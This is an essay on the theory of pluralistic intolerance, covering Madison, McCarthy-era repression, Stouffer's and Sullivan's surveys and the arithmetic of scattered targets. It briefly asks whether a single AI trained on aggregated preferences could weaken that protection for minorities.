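# Pluralistic intolerance: whether disagreement about whom to repress protects minorities, and whether one AI could end that protection

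## How disagreement about enemies could protect minorities

Pluralistic intolerance is a theory of why unpopular minorities can keep their freedom in a country where most people want to take some group's freedom away. The American political scientists John Sullivan, James Piereson and George Marcus developed it between 1979 and 1982. They argued that intolerant people often want to silence different groups, and that this disagreement makes it harder for the public to persecute any of them.

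*Intolerance and Political Repression in the United States* (2008), by the political scientist James Gibson, reports on face-to-face interviews with 1,001 Americans in the summer of 2005. Interviewers asked which political group people disliked most, and then what that group should be free to do. The results appear in *Civil Liberties, Human Rights, and Terrorism* (2008), a Center for Democracy and Civil Society newsletter issue that reprinted part of the article. Of those interviewed, 57.5% would not let the group they disliked most make a speech, 59.7% would not let it demonstrate and 61.6% would not let it run for office. Yet Gibson judged that widespread repression had not materialised, although the government had restricted some freedoms, especially those of non-citizens. One possible reason is that no majority named the same group. The Ku Klux Klan came first with 43.7%, followed by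 radical Muslims with 12.9%.

Political tolerance is the willingness to let people or ideas one objects to take part in public life. *An Alternative Conceptualization of Political Tolerance* (Sullivan, Piereson and Marcus, 1979) argues that the problem of tolerance does not come up where nobody objects to a group. *Freedom of Speech in the Post-Floyd Era* (Mutz, 2023) applies this point to surveys. Someone who likes atheists and would let them speak has not shown whether they would tolerate a group they dislike. Sullivan, Piereson and Marcus therefore had each respondent pick a disliked group before asking about its rights, a procedure now known as the least-liked method.

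Repression means restricting a group's speech, assembly, candidacy or other civic rights, by law or by other organised means. Intolerance is an attitude, so a country can have a great deal of it and little repression. A target group is any group that some people want repressed. Intolerance is pluralistic when it is widespread but divided among many target groups, so that no group faces a majority that wants it repressed. It is focused when it settles on one group or a few similar ones. The usual American example of focused intolerance is the early 1950s, when the public broadly agreed that Communists were the enemy. Mutz describes the claim that pluralistic intolerance is safer for society as controversial. *Intolerance and Repression in the United States a Half-Century After McCarthyism* (Stevens, 2019) describes the proposed mechanism as the lack of a "critical mass" of people demanding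 the same restriction.

### A thousand voters and eight groups

Suppose that 800 of 1,000 voters each want to ban one of eight groups, with 100 voters naming each group, and the other 200 want no bans. If voters decide on each ban separately, and everyone who did not name the group votes against banning it, every ban fails by 100 votes to 900. No group loses any rights, even though four in five voters are intolerant.

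In a second electorate, only 550 voters want to ban any group, but all 550 name the same one. The ban passes, 550 to 450, and that group loses its rights even though there is less intolerance than in the first electorate.

Let *t* be the share of voters who want some group banned, and *s* the share of those voters who name the most-named group. A ban passes when *t* × *s* is greater than one half. If *t* is 0.8, more than 62.5% of the intolerant voters have to agree on a target. Even if every voter is intolerant, no ban passes when they split evenly between two targets. If fewer than half of voters are intolerant, no ban passes even when they all agree on a target.

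Minorities in the first electorate are protected because dislikes are spread across groups and each ban is voted on separately, not because voters have goodwill. Of the 900 people who vote against any particular ban, 700 would gladly ban another group. They may be as hostile and as contemptuous of free speech as the 550 who win in the second electorate. Many of them are not being tolerant, by the definition above, when they vote no, because they may have no objection to the group in question.

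Goodwill matters more if the 700 do not care about a ban aimed at someone else's enemy and so do not vote. The ban still fails, because 200 consistent opponents outnumber 100 supporters. But this result now depends on the 200 voting to protect every group, and some scholars whom Mutz cites thought it unlikely that people who tolerate the extreme left would defend the extreme right. If half of the 200 defend only left-wing groups and half only right-wing ones, each vote is tied at 100 to 100.

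### Measuring how scattered the dislikes are

Comparing real countries or years calls for a number that describes the scatter. The effective number of targets starts from entropy, a measure of spread:

H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is a group's share of all the people who name any target, ln is the natural logarithm, and the sum runs over the groups. H is zero when everyone names the same group, and it rises as people's choices spread more evenly across groups. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power H converts it into an effective number of groups. For eight equal targets, each p is 1/8, each term contributes 0.26, and H is 2.08. Raising e to that power gives 8, which matches the actual number of targets.

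In a more skewed case, 520 of the 800 intolerant voters name one group and 40 name each of the other seven, so the shares are 0.65 and seven times 0.05. The large group contributes 0.28 to H and the small ones 0.15 each, for a total of 1.33 and an effective number of 3.8. Voters still target eight groups, but their choices are about as spread out as if they were divided equally among four.

| How the 1,000 voters divide | Effective number of targets | Vote on banning a most-named group |
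|---|---|---|
| 100 name each of eight groups, 200 name none | 8 | fails, 100 to 900 |
| 520 name one group, 40 name each of seven others, 200 name none | 3.8 | passes, 520 to 480 |
| 400 name each of two groups, 200 name none | 2 | fails, 400 to 600 |
| 550 name one group, 450 name none | 1 | passes, 550 to 450 |

The two middle rows show that the effective number of targets alone can't determine whether a ban passes, since an electorate with 3.8 effective targets passes one while an electorate with only 2 does not. The effective number summarises the whole distribution, but a majority vote depends only on the share of voters who name the most common target, so both are worth reporting. In Gibson's 2005 survey, 95.2% of answers to the question about the most disliked group named one of the ten listed groups. The effective number for those ten is about 5.8, and the Klan was named far more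 often than any other group.

### Five assumptions

The result of 100 to 900 depends on five things, and the example shows what happens when each of them gives way.

1. Dislikes stay scattered. Suppose the public blames one group for a bombing, and 60 voters in each of the other seven camps switch to it. Its 100 enemies become 520 and the ban passes. There are still exactly 800 intolerant voters, and 580 of the 1,000 have not changed their minds about anything. Scattered dislikes protect people while they last, but the arithmetic contains nothing that would keep them scattered.

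2. People would not also repress the groups they dislike less. The example gives each intolerant voter one enemy and treats that voter as a reliable opponent of the other seven bans. But 700 intolerant voters named someone other than any given group, and if 401 of them would go along with banning it too, the ban passes. If the same holds for every group, all eight bans pass, and it made no difference that people's first choices were scattered. This looks like the most exposed point in the theory. Gibson (1986), in *Pluralistic Intolerance in America*, found that Americans who supported repression of left-wing groups also supported repression of right-wing groups. In the 2005 survey only 4.1% named Communists as the group they disliked most, yet 53.6% said they would support the authorities in prohibiting a Communist rally in their community. About 85% of respondents also rated at least one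 further group as low as the mildest of their three most disliked. The rally question does have a peculiarity that may flatter the intolerant side: it described a ban that the authorities had already imposed. Going along with such a decision is easier than demanding one, and the theory is mainly about demand.

3. Voters decide on each ban separately. Put all eight bans into one bill. Someone who cares a great deal about one of them and very little about the rest will vote for the whole package, and it passes, 800 to 200. Six camps are already enough, with 600 votes, and they can drop the two bans that none of them asked for. This is logrolling, in which each faction backs the others' measures to get its own. No voter here has to want more than one ban, only to accept the others as the price of it. The deal breaks down if people mind the other bans more than they want their own, for instance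 because some of them belong to a group on the list.

4. A ban needs a majority to adopt and enforce it. Imagine instead a rule under which 100 complaints are enough to remove a speaker from every public hall in town. All eight groups now lose their platform. Scattering the dislikes has become the worst arrangement, because the 550 voters who agree on one enemy would silence only one group under the same rule. A stricter rule works the other way, and a two-thirds requirement would have stopped the 550. Enforcement matters as well as adoption. If carrying out a ban takes the help of many police officers, clerks and neighbours, 900 unwilling people are an obstacle even after some official has signed the order. They are less of one if a few people can do the work.

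5. The harm comes through laws that public opinion demands. Officials can repress a group that the public never asked them to repress. Gibson, in *Political Intolerance and Political Repression During the McCarthy Red Scare*, a 1988 study of repressive laws in the American states, concluded that elites were generally responsible for them and the mass public was not. People can also lose freedom without any law. In the example, one voter in ten wants any given group silenced. A member of that group who deals with ten randomly chosen voters has about a 65% chance of meeting at least one of them, and may decide to keep quiet at work. That is true for the members of all eight groups, where focused intolerance would have frightened only one.

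The fifth problem led Gibson to conclude in 2008 that scattered intolerance did not seem benign in the contemporary United States. Supporters of Christian fundamentalists often felt that they lacked political freedom, although only 39.1% of the public would have supported a ban on a fundamentalist demonstration. Gibson took this as a sign that intolerance can do harm without majority support. The inference is uncertain, since these were reports of how free people felt, and Gibson also suggested that fundamentalists were disappointed at how often government thwarted their aims. Still, even when all eight votes fail and no majority imposes a ban, people may not feel free to speak.

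### Why AI raises the question

Developers can now train one AI system on the preferences of many people, and that system then applies a single policy wherever anyone uses it. A common method is to ask people which of two answers they prefer and use their choices to fit a reward model, which scores answers during the system's training. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes this as compressing human preferences into one reward signal that applies universally. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) points out that there are limits to how pluralistic a single model can be. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) goes further and argues that majority voting and averaging both suppress minority viewpoints. Some of the preferences concern speech.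 In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI had about 1,000 people rank possible answers from a chatbot. The differences between their rankings and the company's written rules clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and critiques of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI used the exercise to revise a single set of defaults, but it adopted only some of the proposed changes, so the participants did not have the final say. A chatbot that declines to help a group write its leaflets also has not banned the group. The resemblance to the thousand voters is still close enough to be worth pursuing, because one training objective can cover the treatment of all eight groups together, and the finished system can operate without the cooperation of the 900 people who would have voted no.

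## From Madison's many factions to McCarthyism (1787–1955)

The idea that disagreement among citizens can protect minorities is much older than the research of 1979–1982. James Madison, later the fourth US president, argued for it in newspaper essays urging New Yorkers to ratify the Constitution. In *The Federalist 10*, Madison (1787) defined a faction as a group of citizens, whether a majority or a minority, who unite around a passion or interest that threatens other people's rights or the good of the community. He thought factions could be removed only by abolishing liberty or giving everyone the same opinions and interests, so a free country would always have them and a constitution could only limit the damage they did.

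Minority factions worried him less, because the majority could vote them down. The danger was a faction that contained most of the voters, and he did not expect morality or religion to hold it back. His main answer was to make the republic larger, for two reasons:

- A larger republic contains more parties and interests, so a majority is less likely to share a motive for invading other people's rights.
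- If a majority does share such a motive, its members will find it harder "to discover their own strength, and to act in unison". People who know that their purpose is unjust also distrust each other more as the number of partners they need grows.

The thousand voters of the earlier example can illustrate both mechanisms. Suppose they live in eight states of 125 people each, and in each state 100 voters want to ban a local enemy while 25 want no bans. Every state passes its ban, 100 to 25. If the states merge and nobody changes their mind, each ban fails, 100 to 900, which is Madison's first mechanism. The second matters when 550 of the thousand share an enemy but live far apart, with no party or newspaper through which to learn that they are a majority. Their ban would pass if it came to a vote, but perhaps nobody would organise one.

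The two mechanisms can fail separately. A war or a spy scandal can defeat the first by giving a divided public a common enemy. Better communication weakens the second, and by the 1950s national broadcasting and opinion polls let a majority of Americans learn its own strength fairly easily.

Madison (1788), in *The Federalist 51*, applied the argument to religion. He wrote that the country's many interests would protect civil rights in the same way that its many sects protected religious rights. He considered one alternative, an authority independent of the majority, such as a hereditary ruler, but thought it precarious because the ruler might side with an unjust majority or turn against everyone.

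Madison called unequal property the most common and durable source of faction, and his examples of bad projects included paper money and the abolition of debts. He was not writing mainly about unpopular political groups. Creditors who vote against abolishing debts are protecting their own money. Someone who dislikes atheists has no comparable reason to defend Communists, so Madison's argument is weaker when applied to dislikes instead of interests. It also works only where the larger public makes the decision, so a group whose enemies dominate one state is still exposed to that state's legislature.

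### The pluralists and their second safeguard

The political scientist Robert Dahl turned Madison's argument into a general account of American politics in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956). He held that Madison had given too much credit to constitutional machinery and too little to the variety of groups in society. According to Dahl, elections seldom reveal what a majority wants on a particular policy, and most policy comes out of bargaining among minorities. Because a majority rarely acts together, it is poorly placed to tyrannise anyone.

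Many pluralists also relied on leaders to protect minorities. According to Joseph Femia's *Elites, Participation, and the Democratic Creed* (1975), the orthodox view by the early 1960s was that most citizens had only a superficial commitment to democratic norms, that elites were the main carriers of those norms, and that much wider participation would expose institutions to authoritarian pressure. Critics such as Jack Walker, in *A Critique of the Elitist Theory of Democracy* (1966), called this view the elitist theory of democracy, a name it still has. Madison had expected an intolerant public to be too divided to repress minorities, whereas proponents of the elitist theory relied on tolerant leaders to restrain the public. Both safeguards should have worked in the United States after 1945, but neither protected Communists.

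### What happened to Communists

The anticommunist campaign known as McCarthyism began before Senator Joseph McCarthy became famous in 1950 and continued after his fall. According to Landon Storrs's *McCarthyism and the Second Red Scare* (2015), the target, the Communist Party, was small and shrinking, with about 75,000 members in 1938 and fewer than 10,000 by 1956. The fear had some basis, because more than 300 American Communists had passed information to the Soviet Union, mostly during the Second World War. Then the Soviets built a nuclear weapon sooner than Americans expected, Communists took power in China, and North Korea invaded South Korea.

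The federal government acted against Communists in several ways. The Smith Act of 1940 made it a crime to advocate overthrowing the government, which in effect criminalised Communist Party membership, and the McCarran Act of 1950 required Communist organisations to register. President Truman's loyalty programme reached far more people, screening more than five million federal workers between 1947 and 1956. An estimated 2,700 of them lost their jobs and 12,000 resigned. Congressional committees questioned suspects in public. Ten Hollywood directors and screenwriters who refused to discuss their politics spent six months in prison, and film employers then blacklisted them for more than a decade.

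States had started earlier. Storrs counts 35 that by 1921 had passed laws against sedition or radical labour organising, and 21 that by 1936 required teachers to take loyalty oaths. Washington barred Communist Party members from voting and from public jobs, according to History News Network's *Anti-communist oaths persist despite court rulings*. Oklahoma outlawed party membership in 1955. Decades later, the state's Communist Party lost a booth at a Pride festival because of that law, according to an article on the history website Bunk.

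Madison expected oppression to arise in particular states but not to spread through the union. The 1920s roughly fit that pattern, since state and local officials led the fight against communism once Congress's wartime sedition laws had lapsed. After 1947 the federal government led, and state governments and private employers copied its loyalty programme. By one estimate from 1958, about a fifth of the American workforce faced some kind of loyalty test.

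The harm also spread well beyond Communists. The attorney general's list of subversive organisations grew to about 280 names, and Storrs writes that very few did anything illegal. Accusers wanted to add mainstream groups such as the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People. Many people stopped joining organisations. Opponents could label a union organiser or a supporter of civil rights "Communist", whereas the arithmetic of the thousand voters assumes that everyone can tell who belongs to the target group.

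### Stouffer's survey of 1954

The sociologist Samuel Stouffer measured public opinion while this was going on. Two polling organisations, Gallup and the National Opinion Research Center, interviewed a national sample of 4,933 adults and put the same questions to about 1,500 local leaders. The archive record of Stouffer's *Communism, Conformity, and Civil Liberties Study, 1954* lists 14 leadership roles, including mayors, bar association presidents and union presidents, in cities of 10,000 to 150,000 people.

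Walter Blum and Harry Kalven reviewed the survey closely in *The Art of Opinion Research* (1956). Interviewing ran from May to July 1954, overlapping with the televised hearings that damaged McCarthy, and the agencies completed 84% of the interviews planned for the national sample. Ten questions in a row dealt with an admitted Communist, including whether such a person should work in a defence plant, clerk in a store, teach in a school or college, sing on the radio, or make a speech. Other questions covered socialists, atheists and people whose loyalty had been questioned but who denied being Communists.

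According to Stevens, only 2.3% of the public sample, about 113 people, would have left an admitted Communist's rights entirely unrestricted. This is a strict test, because it excludes anyone who would restrict even one right, and keeping Communists out of defence plants is much milder than silencing them. But most people went further than that, and 68% would not let a Communist give a speech, according to an article in Good Authority.

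Blum and Kalven also report figures for other groups: 31% would have refused to let a socialist speak, and 60% would have refused an atheist. So a majority opposed free speech for at least two groups in 1954, and the usual picture of a public with one enemy is too simple. Stouffer chose the groups himself, so his survey could not establish which one people disliked most, and the least-liked method came later. The result for atheists also counts against the view that majority hostility is enough to produce repression, since no federal programme screened five million workers for atheism.

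Leaders were more tolerant than the public on almost every question. The Harvard Crimson reported at the time that they were about twice as likely to let an admitted Communist speak. This looked like good evidence for the elitist theory, but it did not explain why a country with comparatively tolerant leaders had passed so many repressive laws.

### Gibson's test of the states

If mass intolerance caused the repression, states with less tolerant publics should have passed harsher laws. Gibson tested this in 1988. David Freedman (2005), in *Linear Statistical Models for Causation*, a critical review of statistical methods, sets out the design. Gibson scored each state's repressive legislation from 1945 to 1965. From Stouffer's interviews he then calculated an average tolerance score for the public in 36 states and for leaders in 26. He estimated an equation of this form:

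Repression = β₁ × mass tolerance + β₂ × elite tolerance + error

All variables are standardised, so each β is the change in repression, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in one kind of tolerance, holding the other fixed. The coefficient for the public, β₁, was −0.06, close to zero, and the coefficient for leaders, β₂, was −0.35 and statistically significant. States with more tolerant leaders had less repressive laws, while the tolerance of ordinary people seemed to make little difference. Gibson based his conclusion about elites on these results.

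This is consistent with Stouffer's finding that leaders were more tolerant on average. Leaders could be more tolerant than the public in every state and still differ enough between states to explain which states passed the harshest laws.

Freedman was not persuaded, because the two coefficients did not differ significantly from each other, even though only one was clearly different from zero. The data were therefore too weak to separate masses from elites. The timing is also a problem, because Stouffer's interviews took place in 1954, after many of the laws the model is meant to explain, and laws can change opinion as well as follow it.

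The samples raise further doubts. A national sample of 4,933 spread over at least 36 states averages at most about 137 people per state, and random error in such small samples tends to push an estimated effect towards zero. The "elites" were local figures such as mayors and union presidents, and Stouffer's list had no category for state legislators, who voted on the laws. Gibson's result is best read as a failure to find the effect of mass opinion that the elitist theory predicted, and it is much weaker evidence that leaders were the cause.

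Even so, it casts doubt on the fifth assumption, that the harm comes through laws that public opinion demands. If leaders can start the repression themselves, a minority needs both a public that disagrees about whom to repress and leaders who do not want to repress it, or who would be worse off for trying. There may also be no single elite to blame, since Congress passed the McCarran Act over Truman's veto. Philip Tetlock, Brian Gaines and colleagues argue from surveys in Canada and the United States that the important contrast is between rival elites competing for power, and the Red Scare fits that description well.

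### Permission and demand

A defender of the older view can reply that the public only had to let leaders act, not demand that they do so. Suppose a state can pass an anticommunist law whenever at least half its voters are hostile to Communists, and every state is well above that threshold. Leaders will then determine which states pass laws, and the coefficient for mass opinion will be near zero. No state could have passed a law without that hostility, but a comparison between states would not show this because all of them had enough of it.

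Stouffer's own results suggest that the public permitted repression more than it demanded it. When interviewers asked people what they worried about, fewer than 1% mentioned Communism or civil liberties. Even after seeing a list of political problems, only 12% expressed concern about Communism. Blum and Kalven add that 30% could not name any member of Congress active in investigating Communists, not even McCarthy. Stouffer said that Americans "do not lie awake nights worrying about either communists or civil liberties". Such people are unlikely to campaign for a loyalty programme, though they may not object to one.

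There was also some public demand for repression. Storrs writes that the issue of Communists in government helped Republicans make large gains in the 1946 elections, and that this led Truman to expand the loyalty programme. A fairly small number of voters who care about an issue can frighten politicians when nobody opposes them.

Scattered dislikes are a weaker obstacle to repression when officials need voters only to permit it. If officials in the eight-group example banned one group on their own initiative, only the 200 voters who want no bans would object, and the ban would survive if repealing it took a majority. Officials could ban all eight groups this way, one at a time. Repression is still easier when dislikes converge on one group, because fewer people object. A politician who attacked Communists in 1954 had little reason to fear a backlash from voters.

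Better evidence could separate the two readings. State polls repeated from the early 1940s would show whether hostility rose before or after the laws. Election results would also help. Legislators who opposed repression should have lost support if voters demanded it, but most should have been safe if voters merely allowed it. Politicians may also have misjudged the public. In *Red Scare?*, a study of McCarthy's influence on elections, Adam Berinsky and Gabriel Lenz note that politicians stood by partly because they thought the public supported him. What leaders believe about public opinion can restrain them even when they are mistaken.

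The most useful comparison would be with groups that much of the public was willing to defend. If officials repressed those groups just as easily, public permission did not matter much either. One case suggests that it did not. After the courts had limited the use of sedition laws against Communists, FBI director J. Edgar Hoover began a secret programme to disrupt them. Storrs reports that it soon reached the civil rights, antiwar and feminist movements. The many supporters of those movements could not object to the programme because they did not know about it.

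## The 1978 survey that found scattered targets (1979–1982)

Surveys in the early 1970s suggested that Americans had become much more tolerant since the McCarthy years. Clyde Nunn, Harry Crockett and Allen Williams repeated Stouffer's study in their *National Study of Tolerance and Political Ideology, 1973*, again questioning both the public and civic leaders, according to its 2007 archive record. James Davis compared Stouffer's answers with newer ones and found that tolerance had risen by 22 points. Stouffer had expected a rise, partly because younger people were staying in school longer. But *Education and Political Tolerance* (Bobo and Licari, 1989) reports that schooling explained only 4 of the 22 points.

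These studies had mostly asked about groups on the left. The General Social Survey, a national survey, took up Stouffer's questions in 1972. *The Skeptics are Wrong Part 3* (Stevens, 2018) lists its targets. The survey first asked about an opponent of all religion, a supporter of government ownership of big industries, and an admitted Communist. It added a gay man in 1973, but did not add someone who believed Black people to be genetically inferior or someone who wanted the military to run the country until 1976. Sullivan, Piereson and Marcus suspected that Americans had stopped fearing Communists and atheists, and that researchers had mistaken this for greater tolerance of enemies.

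A little algebra shows how that could happen. Let *d* be the share of people who object to Communists and *r* the share of those objectors who would still let a Communist speak. If everyone without an objection would allow the speech, the survey records

Measured tolerance = (1 − *d*) + *d* × *r*

Suppose 90% of people object and a quarter of the objectors would allow the speech. Measured tolerance is then 32.5%. If the share who object falls to 60% and nothing else changes, measured tolerance rises to 55%. That is about the size of the increase Davis found, yet the remaining objectors are as intolerant as before. Measured tolerance would also reach 55% if 90% of people still objected but *r*, the share of objectors who would allow the speech, doubled to one half. That would be real progress by the definition Sullivan and his colleagues used. Stouffer's questions can't be used to distinguish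 these two changes, because they measure only total tolerance.

### How the least-liked method works

The least-liked method tries to measure *r* directly, by asking people only about a group they object to. An interview has two main steps.

1. The interviewer shows every respondent the same list of groups, some on the left and some on the right, and asks which one they like least. Respondents can also name a group that is not on the list.
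2. The interviewer inserts that group's name into a series of statements about rights, and the respondent agrees or disagrees with each. One statement was that the group's members should be banned from being president. Others, which Sniderman (2023), in *Political Realism*, gives as examples, concerned whether members should be allowed to teach in public schools, whether the group should be allowed to hold public rallies, and whether the government should tap its phones.

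Agreeing is the intolerant answer to some of these statements and the tolerant answer to others. The sociologist Mary Jackman found in 1973 that people with less education are more likely to agree with simple, strongly worded statements. If agreement always counted as intolerance, that tendency alone would make them look less tolerant than they are.

The answers about rights show how intolerant people are towards a group they dislike, and the choices in the first step show whether different people dislike the same group.

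Sullivan, Piereson and Marcus used samples from Minneapolis and Saint Paul and a national survey in 1978. They published the first results in 1979 and a fuller account in *Political Tolerance and American Democracy* (1982). Large majorities were willing to restrict the rights of the group they liked least, but Communists were no longer the common enemy. People tended to pick groups on the opposite side of the political spectrum from their own.

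The 1982 book also found that different factors predicted whom people disliked and how intolerant they were. Age, religion, race, class, sex and education did more to explain the choice of target, while perceived threat, dogmatism, self-esteem and ideology did more to explain how many rights people would take away.

If people's enemies depend on their religion, class and schooling, a country with many religions and classes should have scattered targets, which is close to Madison's argument about large republics. But ideology also affects whom people target, which makes this less reassuring. Suppose there are only two camps, and everyone in the left-wing camp would ban any of five right-wing groups. Their answers might spread evenly over the five groups, and the public would look much more divided over whom to repress than it is.

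### Had tolerance risen?

Sullivan and colleagues' first conclusion was that there had been "little change between the 1950s and the 1970s" in tolerance, and they called the increases that others had found illusory. The publisher's summary of the 1982 book goes a little further, saying that Americans were probably as intolerant as they had ever been and that only the targets had changed.

The comparison is imperfect because nobody used the least-liked method in 1954. The new figures describe how people in the 1970s treated the group they liked least, while Stouffer's describe how people in 1954 treated Communists, whom some of them probably disliked less than atheists or some other group. Those people would have given harsher answers about the group they liked least, and any respondents who had no objection to Communists also made the 1954 public look more tolerant than it was. A least-liked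 survey in 1954 might therefore have found even less tolerance than Stouffer did, in which case equal scores in the two periods would conceal some improvement. The evidence shows that the 22-point rise was not all growth in tolerance, but it doesn't rule out some growth.

Later data have not settled the matter. Mutz points out that no continuing survey ever adopted the least-liked method, so there is no trend to compare with the General Social Survey's.

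Bobo and Licari tested a related finding by Sullivan and his colleagues, that education had little effect on tolerance once people answered about a group they disliked. Sullivan's team thought earlier studies had found a large effect because educated people were friendlier to the left. Bobo and Licari used the 1984 General Social Survey, which covered 1,473 people and recorded whether they approved of four of its five target groups. Among people who disliked a group, those with more education were still clearly more willing to grant it rights. Much of this difference was associated with scores on a ten-word vocabulary test, which Bobo and Licari treated as a rough measure of how complex a person's reasoning was.

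This counts against the claim that the rise was an illusion, because Americans were getting more schooling throughout the period. The objection is limited, though, because people who stay in school longer may differ from others in ways that schooling did not cause, and even Davis had credited education with less than a fifth of the increase.

The 1979 article soon drew criticism. The political scientist Paul Abramson published *Comments on Sullivan, Piereson, and Marcus* (Abramson, 1980), and Immerwahr published a comment the same year. Another critic, David Lawrence, had found in 1976 that highly educated people were more likely than others to apply general norms of tolerance to groups they disliked. The team answered Lawrence in a short letter, *Reply* (Marcus, Sullivan and colleagues, 1981). They wrote that tolerance "presumes a cost, that of enduring an objectionable group", so a measure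 has to make sure that the respondent objects to the group in question. They claimed only that their measure suited their definition, not that it was better than Lawrence's. They added that they had also asked about each person's second most disliked group and had included some of Stouffer's questions.

The reply is reasonable, but it means that whether the increase in tolerance was "illusory" depends on how tolerance is defined. Communists became safer whether the public had grown more tolerant or had just lost interest in Communism. In 1954, 68% of the public would have stopped a Communist from giving a speech, but by 1984, according to Bobo and Licari's figures, 61% would have allowed it. Stouffer's questions are better for measuring how much hostility a particular group faces, and the least-liked method for measuring how people treat their enemies.

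Sniderman, Brody and Tetlock took a similar view in *Democratic values and mass publics*. They called the new approach "imaginative, but possibly misleading". They thought it was a valuable supplement to the older questions, but objected that Sullivan and his colleagues wanted it to be more than that.

Sniderman has also disputed the finding that liberals are no more tolerant than conservatives when each side is asked about its own enemies. He cites a 1982 study by Herbert McClosky and Alida Brill that scored people on a broad index of support for civil liberties. Among the general public, 66% of liberals scored high, against 23% of conservatives. Among community leaders, the figures were 87% and 35%. Both findings could be right, since a general index doesn't ensure that liberals are asked about people they object to. The dispute matters because scattered targets are much safer if some large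 group of citizens will defend everyone.

### Was the country safer?

The second conclusion, as Mutz reports it, was that pluralistic intolerance is safer for society than focused intolerance. Sniderman summarizes it more strongly, saying that Sullivan and his colleagues saw disagreement about whom to dislike as "the only thing saving us".

The comparative claim could be true even if courts and constitutional rights gave minorities most of their protection, but the stronger claim would mean that those institutions could not restrain a public that agreed on whom to repress.

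The 1978 survey could not test either claim on its own, because it recorded what people would do to a group, not what happened to any group. The argument therefore depends on a comparison with the early 1950s, when hostility was focused and repression was severe. Two periods provide little evidence, especially since the courts had meanwhile limited the use of sedition laws against Communists. The United States might have been safer in the 1970s than in 1954 even if everyone had still named the same enemy.

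The 1984 General Social Survey gives another reason for doubt. It asked everyone about all five of its groups, so a respondent could restrict several of them. Majorities would have let a member of each group make a speech, but majorities would also have barred four of the groups from teaching at a college: Communists (51%), atheists (52%), supporters of military rule (57%) and racists (58%). Whether a group is safe from the majority therefore depends on which right is at stake, and a survey that counts only first choices cannot show this.

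Sullivan and his colleagues did not think the protection was permanent, and they gave the 1950s as an example of a time without it. Sniderman calls the disagreement "happenstance". Sullivan and his colleagues also found that perceived threat was one of the main causes of intolerance, which suggests how the protection might end. A frightening event can make more people want a ban and turn them against the same group.

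The two effects multiply. Suppose 70% of voters want to ban some group and 40% of those voters name the same one, so 28% of all voters support the most popular ban. After an attack, the share who want to ban some group rises to 85%, and the share of those who name the same one rises to 65%. Support for that ban is now about 55%, so it passes. It would have failed with either change alone, with 34% support after only the first and 45.5% after only the second.

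### How many enemies are on the list

Sullivan and his colleagues had criticised Stouffer for choosing the groups in advance, but they also gave respondents a list. Respondents could name a group that was not on it, but most people probably choose from the list they are given. In Gibson's 2005 survey, fewer than 5% of answers were groups not on the list.

This does little harm to the measure of tolerance as long as everyone can find a group they strongly dislike, but it does more harm to the measure of scatter. If a list has two names, Communists and the Ku Klux Klan, and half the public chooses each, the effective number of targets is 2. If the researchers then add the Black Panthers, a Black revolutionary party, and half of those who had chosen Communists pick the Panthers instead, the effective number rises to 2.8, although nobody has changed their mind about any of the three groups. In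 general, if an entry chosen by a share *p* of people splits evenly into *k* entries, the effective number is multiplied by *k* to the power *p*, which here is 2 to the power 0.5, or about 1.4.

Adding groups to the list can hide a majority. If 55% of people name Communists, adding a similar group might reduce that to 40%, but the people who switched would very likely still vote to ban Communists. This is why the question about the second most disliked group is useful, and why Gibson's later finding that people who would repress the left would also repress the right was a serious challenge.

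There is no neutral way to decide how finely to divide the list, but how broadly the law allows a ban to be written gives some guidance. If a legislature can ban only one named organisation at a time, each organisation should count separately. If it can ban "subversive organisations", as American officials did in effect when they put about 280 of them on one list, people who fear different revolutionary groups belong to the same coalition.

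Another objection was to the researchers' list of groups, which included the Black Panthers and the Symbionese Liberation Army, a small armed group that had kidnapped the newspaper heiress Patricia Hearst in 1974. Mutz, who used the least-liked method again in surveys from 2020 to 2022, argues that such lists should leave out groups that commit or incite violence. The US Constitution does not protect speech that amounts to a true threat, and respondents may worry that defending a violent group's rights would sound like condoning its crimes.

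The objection is stronger for some rights than for others. Someone who wants the government to tap kidnappers' phones may only be asking for ordinary police work, and counting that answer as intolerance exaggerates how intolerant the public is. The objection is weaker for a ban on every member of the Black Panthers teaching in a public school, because that goes far beyond ordinary police work.

Leaving out violent groups would also change how scattered the targets appear, though it is hard to say in which direction. People who had named the Symbionese Liberation Army would have to pick another group. The public would look more focused if most of them chose Communists, and less focused if they spread out over the rest of the list. It is also not always clear which groups count as violent. Smith Act prosecutions accused Communists of advocating the overthrow of the government, and a researcher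 in 1954 who accepted that charge would have left Communists off the list, even though they were the one group the country was then repressing.

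## Later surveys: broad intolerance and self-censorship (1985–2019)

A survey that counts only the group each person dislikes most does not measure how many other groups that person would repress. Suppose 10% of the public names each of ten groups as the one they dislike most. The effective number of targets is then 10, the highest possible for ten groups. But if everyone would ban their most disliked group and five others, average support for a ban is 60%. At least one ban would win a majority vote, and all ten would if people spread their extra choices evenly.

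The average depends only on how many groups people would ban:

Average support for a ban = average number of groups a person would ban ÷ number of groups

Suppose people's first choices of whom to ban are spread evenly across ten groups. Average support for banning a group passes 50% once people would ban more than five groups each. Even if they would ban fewer, some groups can face majorities when the extra choices overlap. For example, if everyone would ban four groups, average support is 40%. If everyone also picks their three extra targets from the same seven groups, each of those seven can face a majority of about 53%, while the other three face only the 10% who named them first.

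### People who would repress both sides

Gibson raised this objection in 1986, when he found that people who would repress one side of politics would also repress the other. But how many bans would pass depends on how many people would repress both sides and how many would repress neither. If 30% of people would repress everyone and 70% would repress no one, support for repressing the left correlates perfectly with support for repressing the right, yet every ban fails.

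McCutcheon (1985), in *A Latent Class Analysis of Tolerance for Nonconformity in the American Public*, had looked for such types in a national sample. In latent class analysis, the researcher assumes that a population contains a few hidden types of people, and that everyone of the same type has the same probability of giving a particular answer, then looks for a set of types that reproduces the survey answers. McCutcheon found four types: people who were generally tolerant, generally intolerant, intolerant of the left, and intolerant of the right.

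The theory of pluralistic intolerance is mainly about the last two types, the people who would repress only one side. Suppose each type makes up 20% of the public, the generally tolerant 35% and the generally intolerant 25%. A ban on either a left-wing or a right-wing group then gets 45% of the vote (25 plus 20) and fails. If the generally tolerant and the generally intolerant swap sizes, either ban passes with 55%, though disagreement about whom to repress is the same in both electorates. When the two one-sided types are equal in size, their votes cancel out, and the result depends on whether the generally tolerant outnumber the generally intolerant.

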